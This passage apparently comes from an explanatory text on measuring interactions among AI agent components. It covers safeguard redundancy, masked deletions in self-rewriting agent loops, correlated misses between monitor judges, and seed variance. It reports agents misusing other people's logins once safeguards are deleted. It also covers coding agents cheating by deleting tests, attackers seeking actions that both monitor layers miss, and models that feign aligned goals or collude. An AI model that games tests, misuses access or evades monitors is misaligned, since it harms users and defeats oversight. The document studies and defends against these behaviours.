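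Choosing between subtraction and division after seeing the results would let a seller pick the more flattering figure, as with the order of stacking. B still halves violations when A is present, although it prevents only half as many as it does alone. Poelwijk and colleagues advise researchers to state what independent effects would look like before calculating departures from independence. A study plan could do this in one sentence, such as "we expect the rate with both components to be the product of the two reductions". VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both subtraction and division, along with the actual risk for every combination. Few researchers do this. In a sample of 75 medical studies that VanderWeele and Knol describe, 61% assessed interaction or something like it, and only one reported it by subtraction.

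### All 32 versions of a question-answering agent

Few studies of AI agents test enough configurations to calculate interactions. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every configuration of an agent with five components. These are capability components, meant to help the agent answer questions correctly, so the study demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about whether safety components help or harm.

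Each component is a short block of text in the language model's instructions:

- Planning tells the model to work out a strategy before each action.
- Tool use gives it commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting its answer.
- Memory tells it to keep track of what it has found.
- Structured reasoning makes it set out its evidence, what is missing and the next step.
- Reflection makes it ask after each step whether it is getting closer to an answer.

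Liu ran all 32 configurations on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and allowed up to four reasoning steps per question. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source, and answers receive an F1 score from 0 to 1 based on how closely their words match the correct answer. GSM8K questions are school mathematics problems, scored by the share of exactly right answers. The full study also includes smaller selections of configurations and four other models, for a total of 118 configurations and more than 32,000 answered questions.

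On HotpotQA, the agent with tool use alone had the highest score, 0.284, and the full system scored 0.210. The sixteen configurations with tool use scored between 0.142 and 0.284, and the sixteen without it between 0 and 0.099. Liu calculated exact Shapley values, which average a component's effect over all the orders of adding it:

| Component | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, tool use always first | GSM8K |
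|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.237 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.012 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | −0.007 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.044 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.035 | −0.057 |

The middle column uses the same scores but counts only the orders in which tool use comes first, because of how the agent submits its answers. This calculation is not Liu's.

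Planning had the most consistent effect of the four smaller components on HotpotQA. It lowered the score when added to 15 of the 16 combinations of the other components, and Liu's 95% interval for its Shapley value, −0.055 to −0.003, is entirely below zero. Planning raised the score only for the agent with tool use, memory and structured reasoning, from 0.183 to 0.210.

### Two harmful additions that nearly cancel out

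Structured reasoning and reflection behaved more strangely:

| HotpotQA score | Neither | Reasoning only | Reflection only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tool use | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.054 | −0.048 |
| With tool use | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.271 | +0.126 |

Either component alone substantially lowers the score of the agent with tool use. If the two losses added up, the agent with both components would score 0.145, but it scores 0.271, almost what it scored with neither. Each component therefore lowers the score when the other is absent and raises it when the other is present. The three-way interaction is 0.126 − (−0.048), or about 0.175 before rounding, which Liu reports as the largest interaction in the data.

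This estimate is also very uncertain. Liu's 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and the same calculation on GSM8K gives only 0.01. The interaction of reasoning and reflection also varies with the other components present. It averages 0.031 across the eight combinations of the other three components, which matches the figure in Liu's pairwise model, but it is 0.151 with tool use and planning and only 0.006 with tool use and memory. All these scores come from a single seed. When Liu repeated the main configurations with ten seeds, the averages gave an interaction of 0.045 with tool use, about a third of the original 0.126.

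### Can a step-by-step search find the best set?

An engineer who can't test all 32 configurations might use greedy selection, which keeps adding whichever component raises the score most and stops when none does. Liu reports that this fails on GSM8K. Tool use alone scores 0.220, and Liu states that the search stops there because adding any one other component lowers the score. The best configuration combines tool use with structured reasoning and reflection, and scores 0.430.

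Liu's scores contradict this account. Tool use with reflection reaches 0.330, so the search would not stop at 0.220. If that is the best pair, greedy selection would next add structured reasoning and reach the best configuration, at 0.430, two steps after 0.220. The table does show a difference between 0.220 and 0.430, but it is not an example of greedy selection failing.

On HotpotQA, removing components one at a time from the full system misses a higher-scoring agent. The full system scores 0.210. The best single removal is memory, which raises the score to 0.254, and removing planning next raises it to 0.271. That leaves tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Removing any one of these lowers the score, so the search stops. It never reaches tool use alone, which scores 0.284, because it would first have to accept a two-component agent that scores 0.217 or 0.212. An engineer who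 started with no components and added them one at a time would stop at tool use alone. Both engineers would have reason to believe that no change could improve their agent.

The same problem occurs in evolution. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes pairs of mutations that are each harmful alone but beneficial together, and reports a proof that a set of gene combinations can have more than one peak only if it contains such a pair. In Liu's agent, the two peaks differ by 0.013 on one seed, so stopping at the lower one would make little difference, if any. Testing pairs of removals as well as single ones would have led from the lower peak to the higher one.

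### Why addition predicted best although signs flipped

Liu fitted two formulas to the 32 HotpotQA scores. The additive formula has six numbers: a starting value and one fixed effect for each of the five components. The other adds an interaction for each of the ten pairs of components, for a total of sixteen numbers. To compare their predictions, Liu left out one configuration at a time, fitted each formula to the other 31 and predicted the missing score.

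| Formula | Variation explained in the scores used for fitting | Variation explained in scores left out |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| With pairwise interactions | 93.7% | 74.8% |

Although the larger formula fitted the data better, it predicted worse, which suggests that its extra terms were partly fitting noise. Adding more terms wouldn't help. Jaeger and colleagues observe that a formula with one term for every configuration fits any data perfectly, including random data.

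Liu concludes from the additive formula's success that practitioners can assess each component independently, but argues elsewhere in the same study that no ranking of components can be reliable, because a component's effect may change sign. Both statements describe the same 32 scores, and they can seem compatible because tool use has such a large effect. Whether tool use is on accounts for about 86% of the variation, so any formula that includes it will do well overall, even if it is a poor guide to smaller choices. The additive formula gives structured reasoning a fixed benefit of about 0.012, but adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tool use lowered the score by 0.067. The formula also ranks tool use with reasoning and reflection above tool use alone, although tool use alone scored higher.

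The evidence for the sign changes is weak as well. Liu checked how often a component added more to a larger set of components than to a smaller set contained in it. This happened in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%. If the true effects added up, random error alone would produce about 50%, which is within Liu's interval of 43% to 66%. In 18 of the 20 comparisons with the largest gaps, the component's effect changed sign. In one, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. None of the 20 was individually significant after a correction for making 325 comparisons, all of which reuse the same 32 scores. The study therefore can't show which reversals would recur with another seed.

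### Half of the agents could not submit an answer

The tool-use component includes the command for submitting an answer, so configurations without tool use lacked that command. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains their low scores. On GSM8K, the five Shapley values add up to 0.240, the same as the full system's score, which implies that the baseline scored zero.

This is a strict dependency, and it affects every comparison between the two halves of the study. A component that improves the agent's reasoning can't show much benefit if the agent has no proper way to report its conclusion. So part of the three-way interaction of 0.175 may come from a floor effect in the agents without tool use. Liu could have avoided this by giving all 32 configurations the same way to submit answers and making only the search commands optional.

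With the existing data, the closest substitute is to admit only the baseline and the configurations with tool use, as in the middle column of the Shapley table. Tool use still gets credit for both searching and submitting, but the other components' credits now measure their effects on agents that can answer. Reflection's credit changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, and the harm from memory nearly triples.

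The floor also weakens Liu's sham control, which tested whether longer instructions alone caused the interference. Liu compared agents that had two or four real components with agents that had meaningless text of the same length. The agents with real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, and those with padding scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concludes that the content of the components causes the interference. But scores near 0.03 are typical of agents without tool use, so the padding probably replaced the submission command along with everything else. Adding padding to the tool-use text would have tested whether length alone can reduce the score from 0.284.

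### Does the full system always lose?

Liu's main claim is that in every setting tested, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full system. This could easily happen by chance. If all sixteen configurations with tool use were equally good, random error would put a configuration other than the full system first fifteen times out of sixteen. Supporting the claim requires a comparison chosen in advance and repeated with new seeds, and only the test of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA was repeated with new seeds.

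Wording also affects the results. When Liu rewrote the instructions in three styles, tool use alone beat the full system in all three, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the rankings of six configurations agreed only loosely between styles, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. In a preliminary test, reordering the text blocks changed results by up to 62% for planning and tool use, so an apparent interaction between two components may partly depend on which one comes first.

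One of the main results reversed with the larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 but raised the large model's by the same amount, from 0.369 to 0.441. The large model's full system scored 0.372, which was not statistically significantly below its best configuration (p = 0.13). Liu reports that all the configurations tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398, but also that memory lowered one of those scores by 5%. Both can't be true, because a 5% drop would fall outside that range. The two Llama models differ in more than size, and the large one ran in a compressed form, so the reversal can't be attributed to size alone. An engineer who replaces the model behind an agent would still be wise to measure the interactions again.

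## Why can removing a needed safeguard appear to change nothing?

In the first example of components A and B, removing either one barely changed the agent's success because the other prevented most of the same failures. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) call a deletion masked if harm stays low before and after it because the remaining safeguards still block the harm. The same thing happens inside neural networks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that disabling three parts of GPT-2-small that supply the right name in a sentence changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup parts took over. Disabling both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

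### Margin in a table of sixteen configurations

So and colleagues measured harm for every combination of four written safeguards. Their agent, which ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and had notes containing login details. In some tasks, which we can call trap tasks, the login for the app it needed belonged to another person, and the agent could do the job without it. A program recorded misuse if the agent did anything in that person's account beyond logging in. The safeguards were:

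- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use a noted login only if it matches the user's own.
- PROFILE tells it to check whose account it is in after logging in.
- CAUTION tells it to use only logins that belong to the user.

These are the percentages of trap-task runs with misuse:

| Kept from AUTH and VERIFY | With PROFILE and CAUTION | With PROFILE only | With CAUTION only | With neither | Margin |
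|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AUTH only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| VERIFY only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Neither | 5.8 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 0 |

The full system is at the top left. Removing AUTH from it raises misuse to 0.8%, and removing any other single safeguard leaves misuse at 0. In a leave-one-out test, all four would therefore look nearly useless, although removing all of them raises misuse to 69.2%. Add-one-in effects are more informative here. Adding AUTH alone to the baseline cuts misuse from 69.2% to 0, and VERIFY alone cuts it to 0.8%.

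The last column gives the margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose loss leaves the agent unprotected. So and colleagues count a configuration as protected if its harm rate h is at most τ = 5%. For a configuration T,

m(T) = the smallest number of safeguards in T but not in T′, over all T′ contained in T with h(T′) > τ.

No single removal from the full system takes misuse above 5%, but removing both AUTH and VERIFY raises it to 5.8%, so the margin is 2. Without VERIFY, the margin is 1, because removing AUTH as well would raise misuse to the same 5.8%. A leave-one-out study of a protected system can show whether its margin is 1 or more than 1, but it can't distinguish a margin of 2 from a margin of 4.

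The margin depends on the limit τ. At τ = 10%, PROFILE and CAUTION together would count as enough, and the full system would have a margin of 3. The margin would also be 3 if the audit no longer treated the account check required by PROFILE as misuse. When So and colleagues repeated their analysis without counting that check as misuse, their conclusions held.

With four safeguards, there are 32 ways to delete a single one, counting every combination of safeguards one could start from. So and colleagues used one set of tasks to sort these deletions by whether the resulting configuration was still protected, then measured new misuse on another set. The 22 deletions that left a protected configuration caused new misuse in 1.6% of runs, compared with 42.2% for the 10 that left an unprotected one. If a deletion causes new misuse with probability q, a test with k independent trap tasks has a 1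 − (1 − q)ᵏ chance of detecting it at least once. With four trap tasks, that chance is about 6% for the first group and 89% for the second.

A model's own habits can also hide a safeguard's effect. In another test, So and colleagues deleted the rule that told a customer-service agent to ask for confirmation before changing a record, and the agent still asked before all 136 changes. The rule would look useless even in an add-one-in study, but that finding would apply only to models with the same habit.

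### What happens when a program makes the deletions

Some developers let an agent rewrite its own instructions and keep each rewrite only if it passes an acceptance test, usually by solving more tasks than the previous version. This loop is a chain of small ablations, each starting from the last accepted version. So and colleagues ran 411 of these loops in AppWorld and in OpsSim, a simulated computer service where careless cleaning deletes data that is still in use. In 393 loops, each round proposed deleting one safeguard at random. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. Most loops had eight rounds and tested both versions on 40 tasks per round, including about four trap tasks.

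With DeepSeek in AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on task success, so chance determined most comparisons. A test that accepted any version with more successes approved 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops reached an unprotected configuration, and four of them had no safeguards left. A significance test, which requires a gain too large to attribute to chance, approved 4% of the proposed deletions and left all six loops protected.

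The test results did not reveal the lost margin. Across the three acceptance rules that ignored harm, the loops made 32 masked deletions. The batches used to evaluate those deletions contained 114 trap tasks, none of which showed any new misuse.

A stricter rule also rejected a deletion if any trap task in the batch showed new misuse. In one loop under this rule, the agent lost PROFILE, then AUTH, then CAUTION, which left only VERIFY and lowered the margin from 2 to 1. The final agent misused a login in 2.5% of runs on new tasks, still within the limit. But when So and colleagues ran the same instructions with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused a login in 57.5% of runs, compared with none of 40 runs when it had all four original safeguards.

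AUTH looked redundant under DeepSeek, which could use either AUTH or VERIFY, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on AUTH. Under Qwen3-30B, among the agents that the loops produced, those with AUTH and at least one other safeguard misused a login in 2 of 200 runs. The agent with AUTH alone did so in 9 of 40 runs, and those without AUTH did so in 89 of 200.

Qwen3-30B completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few companies would choose it for this job. Two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs with VERIFY alone. Margin is also a rough guide to the effect of changing models. Agents with a margin of 1 under DeepSeek had misuse rates from 0% to 57.5% under Qwen3-30B, because margin counts the safeguards that can fail but doesn't identify which ones the next model will follow.

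### Why a larger test can remove more safeguards

The significance test worked in AppWorld because the safeguards there barely reduced task success. When deleting a safeguard does raise task success, the deletion passes the same test, and a larger batch of tasks makes smaller gains detectable.

So and colleagues showed this with CONFIRM, an OpsSim rule that tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything. They controlled how many tasks the rule stopped the agent from finishing by making the owner fail to reply in a fixed share of them. The significance test uses only tasks that one version of the agent solves and the other doesn't. If removing CONFIRM made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks. The agent without CONFIRM would solve four out of four by chance with probability (1/2)⁴ = 6.3%, which is above the usual 5%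 limit, and five out of five with probability 3.1%. It therefore needs at least five extra successes to reach significance.

If CONFIRM blocks 15% of tasks, deleting it should gain about 3 tasks in a batch of 20 and 6 in a batch of 40. The smaller batch will usually reject the deletion, and the larger one will often accept it. These are the loops, out of six, that lost their protection:

| Tasks lost to CONFIRM | Batches of 20 | Batches of 40 | Batches of 120 |
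|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | not tested | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | not tested | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | not tested |

The smallest gain such a test can detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. Each loop also has eight rounds, so a deletion that usually fails the test may still pass in one of them. Before running the loops, So and colleagues predicted that protection would break down at costs of about 20%, 9% and 3% for the three batch sizes, and the results fit these predictions.

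The evidence for the largest batches is weaker than it looks in the table. Each batch was sampled with replacement from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks, so it contained only about 50 different ones. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 decisions to accept a deletion. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

The agent actually finishes more tasks without CONFIRM, so if a test doesn't measure harm, running it on a larger batch makes it more likely that CONFIRM will be removed.

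### Testing the agent with one more safeguard missing

One remedy is to test each proposed version again with each of its remaining safeguards removed in turn, and accept it only if harm stays at or below 5% every time. This gives a direct check that the new version could lose another safeguard. The table compares that rule with others in AppWorld, with six loops per rule:

| Rule for accepting a deletion | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Tasks completed (%) | Misuse under Qwen3-30B (%) |
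|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 | 0.33 | 36 | 48 |
| Also no new misuse in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 41 | 40 |
| Also low misuse in 120 extra runs | 0 | 1.17 | 44 | 21 |
| Also low misuse after each further removal | 0 | 1.33 | 37 | 4 |
| Significant gain in tasks solved | 0 | 1.83 | 39 | 0.4 |

With the 120 extra runs, every agent stayed protected under DeepSeek, but five of the six finished with a margin of only 1. In a version of OpsSim where each hazard had exactly one safeguard, the same rule rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest rule would have accepted. So the audit was large enough to detect harm that was present, but it couldn't detect the loss of a backup, because that causes no harm until something else fails.

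Testing each further removal should have kept the margin at 2, but the margin fell to 1 in four of the six loops because 30 runs are too few to judge a removal reliably. A configuration with a true misuse rate of 10% passes such a check 18% of the time. Even so, the surviving agents did much better under the weaker model and completed about as many tasks as those produced by the simplest rule.

The rule reduced task completion more in OpsSim when the agent had only three steps per task. It kept all six agents protected by keeping three of the four safeguards, but they completed 65% of their tasks, compared with 100% under the simplest rule. Protecting only the text of CONFIRM also kept all six protected and lowered completion by about 5 points. But that requires knowing in advance which safeguard matters, and a leave-one-out study may not show this. The significance test kept the most margin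 in AppWorld, partly because it rejected almost every edit. When an edit truly raised success by 7.5 points, the test accepted it in only 8% of decisions.

The rule also applies only to the complete deletion of safeguards on the researcher's list. When a language model rewrote the instructions freely, all three loops accepted a weaker wording of VERIFY. In three further tests, So and colleagues used GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. It left every rule about logins intact, but in two tests it reworded the notes to tell the agent to use the stored details. Those two agents caused no harm with DeepSeek, but with Qwen3-30B one misused logins in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40.

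So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before the relevant experiments. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted, although none of the misses reversed a claim. For example, they expected the further-removal rule to leave an average margin of at least 1.5, but it left 1.33. They proposed that luck drives deletions in AppWorld after an earlier prediction of real gains had failed to replicate, so this explanation deserves less confidence than their account of batch size.

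### When safeguards miss the same cases

Margin counts how many safeguards an agent can lose, but it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to lose several at once, as happened when Qwen3-30B replaced DeepSeek.

If two safeguards in series miss cases independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate rates, p₁p₂. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general formula:

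P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov,

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. Multiplying the separate rates then gives too low an estimate of the danger.

Yang measured joint misses among the 560 proposed actions that a monitor should have blocked. Counting a request for human review as a catch, the study found:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
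|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed 59 harmful actions, including 29 that both missed. So when one judge failed, the other also failed about half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time across all harmful actions. The fixed rules, which match patterns in an action's text, failed at about their usual rate when the judge in the second row failed.

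Using judges from different companies helped little in Yang's tests. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two triage agents were each wrong in about 19% to 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%.

### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

Yang converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. The derivation is short:

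1. If n independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, all of them miss a share P = gⁿ.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln P = n ln g, so n = ln P / ln g.
3. Real layers have different miss rates, so for k layers Yang uses their geometric mean, g = (p₁p₂…p_k)^(1/k). If their misses are independent, P = p₁p₂…p_k = gᵏ, and n equals k, as it should.

For the two judges, g = 59/560 = 0.105 and P = 29/560 = 0.052. This gives

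n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.3.

The second judge adds about a third of what an independent judge of the same accuracy would add. The 95% interval for the two judges is 1.16 to 1.49. The same calculation gives about 2.1 for the rules and one judge, with a 95% interval of 1.72 to 2.48.

Readers need to know the lowest possible value of n to interpret a result, because it can be above 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the best layer's miss rate, so n can't be lower than ln(smallest p) / ln g. Suppose one layer misses 1% of harmful actions and another misses 50%. Even if the second catches nothing that the first misses, n is 1.74, which looks like near-independence. A short blocklist that Yang tested had this problem. It missed 85.7% of harmful actions, and its pairs with the judges scored 1.91 to 1.97, when the lowest possible values were 1.83 to 1.88.

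A high n doesn't make a layer useful either. On one set of 87 harmful actions, mostly from cloud computing, the fixed rules missed 52.9%. A layer like that lets through about half of whatever its partner misses, however independent it is. Improving a layer's own score may also add nothing to the stack, because other layers can mask an improvement just as they can mask a deletion. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with requests for review counted as misses. Every group of three judges was already catching the actions that the new rules caught, so the stack caught no more than before.

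### Hard cases and shared weaknesses

Two judges may fail together because they share a weakness, such as a blind spot from similar training. They may also fail together just because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard and each judge misses 70% of the hard cases and 4% of the easy ones. Within each group, let the judges err independently. Each judge then misses

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 10.6%,

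and both miss

0.1 × 0.70² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 5.0%.

These invented judges have no shared weakness beyond finding the same cases hard, and they reproduce Yang's figures almost exactly.

Yang tried to separate the effect of a shared weakness from that of hard cases by scoring each case's difficulty according to how many other monitors missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which monitors supplied the score and how the study counted requests for review. We can't treat the rest as evidence of a shared weakness, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it. The joint miss rate is enough for an engineer who only wants to know how much harm the current stack lets through. The cause of the misses matters when choosing a replacement, because a judge with different training might remove a shared weakness but still miss the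 hard cases.

Yang also does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. The data showed no clear link between them, but were too sparse to rule out a substantial one. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

People or language models wrote the test cases in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the monitors. An attacker who knew the rules could look for actions that both layers miss, so an n near 2 doesn't guarantee protection against such an attacker. Stronger safeguards are also harder to assess. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a correlation is undefined if one safeguard never fails in the test, and that the estimate is uninformative if it fails only rarely. One guard model in that study blocked 96%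 of the attacks, which left too few failures to compare with those of other safeguards.

Researchers can test for some shared causes of failure directly by disabling something that several safeguards have in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) does this with simulated groups of three reviewers, where at least two must fail to produce an unsafe result. A shared fault in what the reviewers observed raised the rate of unsafe results from 0.4% to 99.6%. Removing the reviewers one at a time would not have tested that fault.

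### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, each of which fails with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 10%, the same as for one technique alone, so the other nine add no protection.

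They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training.
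- Narrow training, such as practice at writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- A model carries the lessons of its safety training into new situations in a dangerous way.

They suggest combining techniques with different weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, may expose a model that is pretending, but it could fail if the two systems collude. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on two systems opposing each other, but a model that learned early to deceive might evade it. Only the last of the seven conditions listed above clearly threatens both techniques. This limited overlap is a reason to study the combination rather than evidence that it is safe, because nobody has yet shown that debate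 works in a highly capable general system.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The entries in their table are judgements, not measurements, and some are uncertain even by their own account. They mark iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a condition may also fail on different occasions, because a condition in their sense only creates a real chance of failure. If early deception gave each of two techniques a 30% chance of failing, both might fail in 9% of such cases (if the failures were independent) or in 30% (if they always coincided), and the table doesn't show which.

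## How can one seed or a few seeds give the wrong verdict?

Much of the evidence so far comes from experiments run with only one seed. Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness this way, as did Liu when scoring all 32 configurations on HotpotQA. A different seed can shrink an effect, change how the components rank, or make a helpful component look harmful.

### Where the variation comes from

Suppose an engineer trains the warehouse robot twice with the same program and settings. The results can still differ for several reasons:

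| Source | What differs | Do more test episodes average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random starting point of the neural network | No |
| Exploration | Which actions the robot happens to try | No |
| Training environment | Where boxes and people happen to appear | No |
| Data order | Which examples the program learns from first | No |
| Hardware and software | Tiny rounding differences that can grow during training | No |
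| Evaluation | Where boxes and people appear in the test episodes | Yes |

Studies that report "three seeds" don't all vary the same things. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model to find items on a computer screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used, their order and the model's random choices during training, but all three runs started from identical weights. Accuracy varied by only 0.4 to 0.9 points between runs of the best model, which doesn't include any effect of different initial weights. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the weights that training added to the model. A spread between seeds doesn't show which source of randomness caused it, so *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources one at a time.

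Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same agent. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one language model's pretraining twice with the original seed and gave every copy the same safety training. They compared which harmful prompts each copy failed to refuse. In these failures, the new copies were only slightly more similar to the original than a model from a different seed was.

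### A thousand episodes from one agent are one training run

If a researcher trains R agents and tests each for E episodes, the variance of the average result is

σ²_run / R + σ²_episode / (R × E),

where σ_run is the standard deviation between agents and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of the same agent. Testing for longer shrinks only the second term. Suppose that σ_run is 0.5 collisions and σ_episode is 1. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is then:

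| Design | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 agent, 100,000 episodes | 100,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 agents, 100 episodes each | 1,000 | 0.16 |

Treating the first agent's 1,000 episodes as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.03, about a sixteenth of the true figure. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, similarly warns that changes in an agent's score during one training run don't measure how much separate runs differ.

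A long test of one agent is still the right evidence for some decisions. A company about to release a robot needs to know about that robot, and an engineer who switches a payment gate on and off in a finished agent isn't comparing training runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studies this narrower variation, in the final evaluation of trained agents. But for deciding whether to include a penalty in the next training programme, one robot trained with the penalty and one trained without it provide only one result each.

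### Failures that appear in only some runs

An average of one collision per episode could come from ten robots that each average one, or from nine that have none and one that averages ten. The two cases call for different responses, and a study with few runs may not include the dangerous robot.

When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs did very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a researcher who does only ten runs will probably overestimate the average performance and underestimate the variation. In a task with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off it at the start of every episode.

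Dropping the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging makes comparisons steadier. Patterson and colleagues consider this sensible when the results come from games of very different difficulty, but they object to using it to discard failed agents. In a safety study, the worst quarter could contain every failure that the component was supposed to prevent.

Penalties for language models can raise the same problem. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that could cheat, for instance by deleting a test that exposed a bug. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. A penalty that works in only some runs would be harder to judge. Suppose 70% of runs without a penalty produce a model that cheats, compared with 20% of runs with one. A study with one run of each version would find no difference in cheating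 38% of the time and cheating only in the version with the penalty 6% of the time, so it would miss the penalty's large benefit 44% of the time.

### Liu's study, from one seed to ten

Liu repeated some of the HotpotQA configurations with ten seeds and 100 questions per seed. The language model stayed the same throughout, so these are evaluation seeds. Retraining the model each time could only have added more variation. These are some of the F1 scores:

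| Components | One seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection, planning | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Full system | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Tool use, planning | 0.204 | 0.222 |
| Tool use, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| Tool use, planning, reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 |

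Tool use alone still outperformed the full system, but its advantage shrank from 0.074 to 0.056. It won with eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023), so a researcher using only one of those seeds, chosen at random, would have had a one in five chance of reaching the opposite conclusion. Leaving out the original seed, which had suggested the comparison, raises p to 0.046.

The findings about individual components changed much more. On the first seed, memory was the most harmful single addition to tool use, lowering the score by 0.104. Averaged over ten seeds, it was the least harmful, lowering the score by only 0.006. The agent with every component except memory fell from third place to last among the eleven configurations for which Liu lists ten-seed averages.

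With tool use on, the interaction between reasoning and reflection fell from 0.126 to 0.045. An interaction combines four scores, so random errors in all four affect it. Liu had chosen the three-way version of this interaction because it was the largest in the data, which made it especially likely to shrink.

### Why the winner usually gets worse

A measured score is a configuration's true average plus some luck. The configuration with the highest score probably had good luck as well as a high average. The luck won't carry over to new seeds, so the score will probably fall even if the agent hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

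In Liu's eleven configurations, the highest and lowest first-seed scores moved toward the middle when averaged over ten seeds. The overall average fell by only about 0.016, but the top three scores fell by 0.051, 0.051 and 0.084, while the bottom two rose by 0.047 and 0.034. The ten-seed averages include the first seed, so they understate the drop. Over the other nine seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.227.

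The more configurations are compared, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its true value. If sixteen configurations are equally good and their scores vary independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, close to Liu's figure for tool use alone, the winner on one seed will on average score about 0.07 above its true value.

Patterson and colleagues recommend retesting the winner on fresh seeds and reporting only the second result. That gives a fair estimate for the chosen configuration, but the first test may have eliminated a better one. Tool use with memory ranked tenth of eleven on Liu's first seed but second over ten seeds, so a researcher who retested only the top five from the first seed would have eliminated it.

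### An algorithm that seemed to beat itself

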